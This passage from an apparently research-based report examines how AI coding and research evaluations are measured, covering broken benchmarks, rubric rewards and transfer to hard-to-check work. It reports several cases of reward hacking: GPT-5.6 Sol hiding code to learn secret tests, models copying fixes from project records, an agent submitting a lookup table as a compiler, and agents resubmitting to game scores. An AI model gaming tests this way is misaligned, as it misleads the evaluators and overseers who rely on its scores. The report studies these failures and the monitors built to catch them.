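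We can't tell from the table whether the two horizons grow at different rates. The maintainers' figures go up and down between models, and several lie outside the range of task lengths for which the benchmark has much data. METR's confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to +2 months, and METR says this is too wide to take seriously.

### Tests that reject correct code

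Tests can also be too strict, which makes models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

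In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three faults.

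When METR compared test results with maintainers' decisions, it assumed that maintainers would reject all code that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found only one exception, but a sample that small can't rule out an exception rate of up to about 19%. If there were many exceptions, the true gap between how often code passes the tests and how often maintainers accept it would be smaller than METR's figure.

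Models can pass faulty tests by remembering the answer, which lets them score higher than the faults should allow. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that reviewers at OpenAI considered almost impossible, OpenAI found. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or solutions from memory.

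OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks.

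Some broken tasks are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so incomplete code could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

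The only figures for how much this matters come second-hand, from a software vendor's blog. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the records and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered it by only 14, so the model could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking anything up.

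### How to count cheating

Reward hacking causes the same difficulty for time horizons, since someone has to decide how to score an attempt that broke the rules. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review these runs and decide the scores. So even METR's automatically graded suite now depends partly on human judgement.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. METR calculated the model's task horizon in three ways.

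| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

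The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors, judging by OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6.

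The effect seems to have been smaller for an earlier OpenAI model. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours with exploits allowed, which is 2.3 times as long. Two models are too few to show a trend, especially as METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

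### Whether tests lose value as models improve

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that no fixed grader stays effective as models improve, because training also teaches a model to exploit whatever the grader misses. The team compared two versions of its Qwen-Turbo model on three coding benchmarks from the SWE-bench family. One version learned from test results alone. The other's training added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and lowered the reward for shortcuts such as looking up the original fix.

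| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passes without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The version without the monitor scored almost eight points higher on the tests but produced a third fewer clean solutions. Late in its training, the share of clean solutions fell sharply even though the pass rate could still rise.

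The team had already tried to protect the tests by removing later changes from the projects' records and cutting off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. After that, attempts in which the model tampered with the tests succeeded less often than average, but attempts in which it retrieved an existing solution still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team therefore kept reviewing new attempts during training and updating the monitor to detect the shortcuts it found.

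The monitored version may be less honest than it appears, because the same monitor helped train it and was then used to judge which solutions were clean. It could have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The unmonitored version may also be more capable than it appears, since Cursor's result suggests that a model that looks up an answer could often have solved the problem without it.

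Tests can also mislead when the agent isn't trying to cheat. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests used several features together, as a real user would, but required nothing beyond the specification.

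Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it could not group the rows of a joined table, because the agent had written each feature separately. In the error-and-repair model, mistakes like this limit d, the share of errors an agent catches, because no visible test exposes them. MirrorCode might miss some of them too, because Epoch takes its hidden tests from the same collection as the visible ones.

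The most extreme case was a C compiler that did not compile anything. It was a 2,900-line table of results that the agent had obtained by running the test programs through an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, an agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software discarded it because the table scored higher. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, although they found that deliberate exploits like this were rare.

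Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but none eliminated the gap. Larger programs had larger gaps, with the 90th-percentile gap growing by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A better model therefore makes test results more trustworthy for a program of a given size, but people also give better models larger programs to write. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger in practice.

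Adding more tests sometimes helps. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other programs.

### How much of the job is checkable

Tests check whether code produces the expected results. A maintainer also wants code that fits the project, that others can understand, and that won't cause trouble later. Some of these qualities are easy to check. Three of the four passing attempts in METR's first study had formatting or typing errors, which ordinary programs can find in seconds. METR's instructions told the agent to run such programs if the project had them. Developers could therefore close part of the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers by including more automatic checks in the grade.

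Benchmark designers can check some of the qualities that ordinary tests miss by seeing how they affect later work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark from November, agents must keep building on their own code as they add features, upgrade to new versions or make the program faster. Most of the graders also re-test the results of earlier steps. An agent that wrote confusing code at the start should find the later steps harder, so the benchmark can penalize poor structure without anyone having to judge it. This kind of check takes more work than an ordinary test, because the agent has to complete several tasks before the damage shows.

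None of these comparisons covers software for which nobody can write good tests. METR deliberately chose tasks with thorough tests for its first study, and it warns that such tasks may be more clearly defined than most.

The purpose of the code determines how much a test-based horizon overstates a model's usefulness. If someone needs a program to convert some files once and can check the output, passing the tests may be all that matters, and the longer, test-based horizon applies. For a library that hundreds of people will maintain for years, the maintainers' horizon is the better guide.

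## How gains could reach work that is hard to check

Maintainers rejected working code for faults that no test measured. To improve a model at this kind of work, a developer can train it on checkable tasks and hope the skill carries over, or find a way to grade the harder work directly. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asks how much progress in automatically graded areas spills over into other tasks, and where beyond mathematics and coding developers can grade hard problems automatically.

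Toner thought at least one answer had to be favorable for AI to keep advancing rapidly. She guessed that automatic grading would work for only a small share of what people want from AI, but that enough skill would carry over to other work for hand-made datasets of hundreds or thousands of examples per field to cover the rest.

She also separates work that is easy to check from work that has a definite answer. Whether a chemical reaction produces a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must follow strict rules has no single right answer, yet anyone can quickly check it against the rules.

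### Does practice at mathematics help with other work?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. The training method best predicted whether gains would carry over. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than models trained by imitation, which learn to reproduce written solutions.

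The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, with both methods on the same math problems. One version imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the other learned by RLVR.

| Average score on four benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
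| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports a reinforcement learning average of 60.0 for other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0. Much of the rise comes from a planning benchmark on which the base model scored 10.7 and both trained versions scored above 65. On the other three benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, and imitation hardly changed it. The score for following precise instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

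These results support transfer, but only between kinds of checkable work, because a program can score all 12 benchmarks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) also covers only checkable work. Training on 1,700 coding tasks raised the scores of the Kimi K2.7 Code model by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six other coding benchmarks. The paper concludes that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned "a way of finishing work", which included covering the whole specification, testing what the task had asked for, and protecting features that already worked. These habits may be what carries over. In the error-and-repair model, they raise d, the share of errors an agent catches. They should also help an agent with an expense claim, as long as it has something to check the claim against.

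In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to hard-to-check work by testing models on conversation. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. They rewarded some copies for matching a known answer and others according to the scores of a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to score whole responses. A larger language model judged the copies' responses to open-ended requests on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, by comparing them with another model's.

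| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Known answer | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many subjects | Known answer | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

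Training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the gain from direct training on conversation on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Learning the format of a chat probably doesn't explain this improvement, because training the model to imitate 5,000 conversations lowered its scores on both benchmarks. So some skill spreads from checkable to open-ended work, though the gains are well short of those from direct training.

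Models may be able to get better at mathematics without automatic checks. In the table, the copy trained on conversation scored within a point of the mathematics copy on MATH-500, even though it never saw an answer key. It fell behind only on the harder AIME problems, scoring 11.7% against 14.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already reflect whether an answer is correct. There may also have been little to learn, since most of the mathematical gain came within the first 1,000 prompts, as would happen if training mainly made existing skills more reliable. An answer key might give a larger advantage in a much longer run on harder problems.

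The conversation scores also have a weakness, because a model rather than a person judged the responses. That model may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model, which would inflate the scores of the copies trained with the reward model. Longer answers and heavier formatting don't explain the difference, which remained after the researchers corrected for both.

Other studies also find limited transfer to open-ended work. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) write in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that the long reasoning that models learn from RLVR does not generalize well to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. When they trained models to reason before answering and rewarded them with a preference model, scores rose by 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks but by only 1 to 3 points on tasks such as creative writing. *R2-Write* (2026) compared open models with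 and without extended reasoning and found that the reasoning helped their writing much less than their mathematics.

More encouragingly, *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a word-association task improved an eight-billion-weight model on 20 of 23 measures of creativity. Story writing improved even in the smaller models. But on one test of varied word choice, the smallest model's vocabulary score fell by half.

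### What transfer might cost

Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a forum comment how many more samples a model would need if it trained on a checkable task instead of directly on a similar hard-to-check one. He thought it would most likely need 3 to 10 times as many to reach the same performance on the hard-to-check task. His example was using more olympiad problems to teach a model to judge which of two proofs is clearer. He offered no data, and he added that the multiplier would not be constant because returns diminish.

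If the guess were right, transfer would save people a lot of grading time. If a person needs ten minutes to grade each attempt at the hard-to-check task, grading 10,000 attempts would take about 1,700 hours. Transfer would need 30,000 to 100,000 attempts at the checkable task, but a program could grade them all.

Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the multiplier may not exist for some skills. They compared their copies with General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers. General-Reasoner won 30.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems and half as many as the copy trained on conversation. Its developers used a different training procedure, so the comparison isn't exact. But if matching the conversation-trained copy took only 10 times as many questions with known answers, 46 times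 as many should have been enough. Pfau's guess could still be right for his own example but wrong for other skills, because proofs and judgements about proofs are much more alike than mathematics and conversation are.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

If transfer has a ceiling, developers need ways to grade more of the work itself. The most common approach is a rubric, a list of criteria for work that has no single right answer. An expert or a model writes the criteria for a particular request and gives each one a weight. The model in training then writes several answers, and a grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that turns those marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

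R = (P + N) / T

P is the total weight of the desired features the answer has, N is the total weight of the faults it avoids, and T is the total weight of all the criteria. Faults have negative weights in rubrics, but the formula uses their absolute values.

Suppose a baker asks whether to open a second shop. Answer A is short and careful. Answer B is longer and includes a made-up figure for local demand.

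| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the extra rent and wages with likely sales | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Works out how long the baker's savings would last | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a cheaper way to test demand | 1 | No | Yes |
| Presents invented figures as facts | −2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | (7 + 2) / 10 = 0.9 | (8 + 0) / 10 = 0.8 |

Training then works as it does with test results, so the update makes answers like A more likely. A rubric also gives partial credit, so it can rank imperfect answers.

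The approach assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Toner compares this to being able to recognize a good logo but not draw one, as is true of her. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) tested the assumption on short fiction. A model wrote several stories, compared them in pairs and picked the one it judged best. A stronger model preferred these picks to the first model's ordinary stories, by a margin that grew with the number of stories to choose from.

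Training with rubrics can improve a model's performance. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that Scale AI, a training-data company, used rubrics to raise scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench by up to 31% compared with asking a grader for one overall score. This gain is relative, like a rise from 0.30 to 0.39. But HealthBench is also scored by rubrics, so it favors models trained to satisfy them.

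Motwani and colleagues have stronger evidence because they had people judge the stories their model wrote. Their training rubric starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, and the newest criterion gets half of the total weight. The grader, a frozen copy of the original model, compares answers in pairs. An answer's reward on each criterion is the share of the other answers that it beats. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

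With a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not steadily improve. On one fiction benchmark, a model trained on a fixed rubric beat the original model 57.5% of the time, while one trained on a changing rubric beat it 73.9% of the time. On a second writing benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.3 and 80.9. The original model was small, with four billion weights, so beating it does not show that a model writes well.

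### How models exploit rubrics

Either of two failures would reverse the ranking in the baker's rubric. If the grader didn't notice that B's figure was invented, B would score 1.0 and beat A. B would also win if the rubric's author had left out the last criterion, because A would then score 7/8 and B 8/8. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both failures while training a seven-billion-weight model to answer medical and scientific questions.

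For the first, they compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked a panel of three leading models whether the model deserved the credit it had just begun to earn on new criteria. With the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the new medical credits at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

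Before training, the weak grader agreed with most of the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but training then steered the model toward answers that the grader wrongly credited. The factor 1 − a − b doesn't account for this danger. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. Graders also credited points that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the one required.

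The second failure remained even with the stronger grader. When the panel of three models used the rubrics to compare medical answers, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. It is much easier to list ten facts that belong in an answer than all the ways an answer can mislead. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

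No people compared these answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting. But the reversal is hard to attribute to poor judges, because both comparisons used the same judges.

A rubric can also fail to measure simple qualities. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model learned to write more like human experts, and its score on a learned rubric rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 10.0 for the experts. But its texts shrank from an average of 5.1 paragraphs to 3.6, while the experts' texts averaged 6.9. When the researchers added a reward that a program calculated from surface features such as paragraph count, the average rose to 5.7 paragraphs and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

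The wording of a question can make a model judge unreliable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gave small models a story and a scrambled copy of it. One fine-tuned model chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better", but only 13% of the time when asked which was "more creative", probably because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". A writer model trained on that judge's verdicts about creativity could have earned high rewards for nonsense.

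Researchers are trying to fix rubric-based training at several stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each step, so the model never trains on the same full list twice. It also uses a stronger judge from another model family to check whether the training grader has begun to overrate the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a grader known biases to detect when a model starts to exploit them. The changing rubric for fiction follows the same reasoning as *The Verification Horizon*, which argues that graders must change with the models they train.

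### Comparing answers with a reference

Grading is easier with a correct answer to compare against. Exact matching works for a number but not for an explanation that could be worded in many ways. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes the usual solution, a model trained to predict whether an answer means the same as the reference. Yin and colleagues used such a grader for their questions from many subjects. It gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it couldn't find a final answer.

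The copy trained this way improved about as much in mathematics and coding as the copy trained with a mathematics answer key, and it won slightly more comparisons in conversation. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 43.4% to 38.9%, but that is a difference of about nine questions out of 198 and could be chance.

The main weakness of such graders is that they can accept answers that only resemble the reference. This error can be large even in mathematics, where one language model passed a third of wrong answers on MATH-500. Graders may also reject an answer that is better than the reference, such as a stronger legal argument, because it is different.

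*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) avoids this comparison by turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. Across seven open-ended benchmarks, two models trained this way averaged 2.6 and 3.3 points higher than the same models trained on human preferences. But the training rewards a model for recognizing a good answer, so it still relies on that skill transferring to writing one.

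All of these graders take work to prepare, so how widely they are used will depend partly on what developers will pay. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million training tasks at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. It also estimates that training on one hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of computing power, which would justify spending a similar amount to create the task. A company could therefore afford to pay an expert to spend a day on a rubric if a model could then do all the grading.

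Some work needs more than a rubric or a reference answer, because nobody knows the result until somebody runs an experiment. Wing VC describes companies such as Periodic Labs, whose robotic laboratories test the materials a model proposes and use the outcome as the reward. This bases the grade on a real result, but it doesn't make the check quick or cheap.

### Formal proofs

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It needs no reference solution, so it can reward a proof that no person has thought of. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned mathematics from such rewards, without people grading its proofs.

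The same idea works for software. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model wrote programs together with proofs that they met a formal specification, and a verifier checked them. The model trained only on Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, but its success rate on coding tasks in another system, Verus, rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. The share of its Verus submissions that the verifier could not read also rose, from 51.0% to 70.4%, apparently because the model hadn't learned to write Verus code. The readable submissions succeeded much more often than before.

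A correct proof can still prove the wrong thing if the formal statement is wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the verifier will accept the proof. Somebody has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the original items. For many kinds of work, such as advising the baker, nobody knows how to write a complete specification.

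### Were the Olympiad proofs hard to check?

In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest asks for full written proofs, and OpenAI's system wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown presented the result as progress on tasks that are hard to check, because the proofs run to several pages and experts may need hours to grade them.

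There is a good case for this reading. An answer key can't grade a proof, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) found that about 34% of a model's correct answers to school mathematics problems had working that failed at least one check. Grading proofs by hand would be far too slow for training. If OpenAI found a way to automate this grading, the method might also work for legal analysis or research reports.

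The opposing reading is that proofs are harder to check than a number but still easier than most work. Mathematicians nearly always agree about whether a proof is valid, and in principle anyone could translate it into a formal language and check it with a program. A model could therefore have learned a skill specific to mathematics, such as an internal proof checker, that wouldn't help it judge a business plan. The study of school problems also partly supports this reading, because a program did the checking and most of the faults it found were arithmetic errors and inconsistent numbers.

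Redwood Research also doubted that the advance mattered much outside mathematics. Google DeepMind had done equally well, probably without the same technique, which suggests that the field was already close to a gold medal. Redwood guessed that OpenAI's advance would add less than three months of progress in agents' software engineering, but thought better verification might help with qualities such as clear code.

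Wei's five conditions explain why the two sides disagree. An Olympiad proof meets two of them, because it is objectively right or wrong and expert graders score it consistently, but it fails two others, because checking it by hand is slow and doesn't scale. A business plan fails all four. The 2025 result is therefore reasonable evidence that developers can get past slow and expensive grading when experts agree on the answer, but much weaker evidence about work on which experts disagree. Higher scores at later Olympiads can't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect them. A better test would be whether the same method produces large gains on something like legal analysis, as judged by lawyers who did not write the training rubrics.

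### Turning research into a score

People can sometimes grade research automatically, even though it depends so much on judgement, by choosing a number that represents the goal. Agents can then work to raise that number. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the goal was to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 if it matched a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

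The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could discover a correct label by changing one prediction, resubmitting the results and seeing whether the score went up. On a coding version of the problem, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so the weak model's labels no longer mattered. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they had applied the method poorly, but also noted that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of a particular model and dataset.

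Anthropic's larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model and received a score.

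The score measured how far a method moved the model from its original result toward a perfect one. A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark, for example, had closed half of the gap. Each behavior had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the fractions closed. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives a geometric mean of 40%, while making no progress on even one benchmark gives zero. This made it harder for agents to succeed by exploiting a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark for each behavior hidden.

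According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten behaviors, the top method also improved scores on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked toward only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviors, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The human figure is an average of six proposals, and Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best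 of those six. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Detected reward hacking was rarer than in the earlier study. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. No flagged attempt became a reported result, but the researchers warned that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

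In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its safety training. It closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from the automated audit that the agent was optimizing, so this result is less informative about real behavior than the tests on hidden benchmarks.

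Together, the two studies show that agents can do research well when someone has already turned the goal into a good score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare problems have no benchmark yet, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Progress on those failures could be slower because each score takes long to obtain.

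Some research may have no good score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that for the hardest parts of AI safety research, a person's approval doesn't show that the work is correct, so training on approval isn't enough. They see two ways forward. One is to train on easier tasks and rely on transfer. The other is to improve the grading, for example by splitting a hard task into parts that people can check. Anthropic's researchers did roughly the second when they chose the benchmarks and left the search for methods to the agents. But whether a set of benchmarks captures honesty is itself hard to check, and people still made that judgment.

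## How fast AI improves at work that people must judge

In June 2026 Anthropic and Toby Ord disagreed about whether AI improves more slowly at hard-to-check work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that every capability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has "so far followed the same curve". Ord replied that AI improves less at hard-to-check work and may level off at a lower level there.

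The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic also says that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals. Anthropic accepts that Claude is worse at hard-to-check work than at easy-to-check work, but sees no sign that it is improving more slowly there. Ord's reply also raises the possibility that AI could improve at both kinds of work together for a while before reaching a ceiling on hard-to-check work. To rule that out, researchers would need several years of scores on the same tasks from graders whose standards don't change. Anthropic's figures for open-ended work cover six months or less.

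### What Anthropic measured

The first figure comes from sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A Claude model read each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such session, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to a computing cluster where a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

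The figures are good evidence of improvement, but they don't reliably show how fast it happened. The rise is almost too fast to reflect ability alone. If the tasks had stayed the same and success had followed METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, a rise from 26% to 76% would mean the horizon doubled about every seven weeks. The fastest doubling time in METR's January figures was 89 days. Anthropic's staff choose which tasks to give Claude, and they may have become better at instructing it. Anthropic also warns that changes in workload can move the success rates in the short term.

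Code quality has no score, so the evidence is opinion. Many, but not all, of the company's engineers thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Opinions from two points in time are too few to show whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down.

The most relevant test compared Claude's research decisions with people's. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude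 Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, better 51% of the time. The figure was 55% for Opus 4.6, 59% for Opus 4.7, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score of 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5's judgement was as good as theirs. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't automatically favor models. But it may still be wrong about their suggestions. Nobody tried them, so the judge had to predict their results, while it had the actual results of the researchers' choices. With 129 moments, each score has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the steady rise across four models is more convincing than the difference between any two of them.

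Anthropic has measured much faster improvement on a task with a fixed goal. It gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. A 52-fold speedup and a 64% win rate have no common unit, so "the same curve" can mean little more than that both measures are rising.

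Anthropic also argues that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. This argument is reasonable, since no simple program can score the explanation of a joke. However, anyone who gets the joke can judge the explanation at once, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research topic was worth choosing.

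### Professional tasks compared by experts

Tests that people grade avoid the problem of a model judging its own family. One of the broadest is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote for a possible client. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

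Other experts in the same occupation graded 220 of the tasks. They saw the request and ranked two or more pieces of finished work without being told which came from a person. In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work judged at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro achieved that score by beating the human expert 60% of the time and tying 14% of the time.

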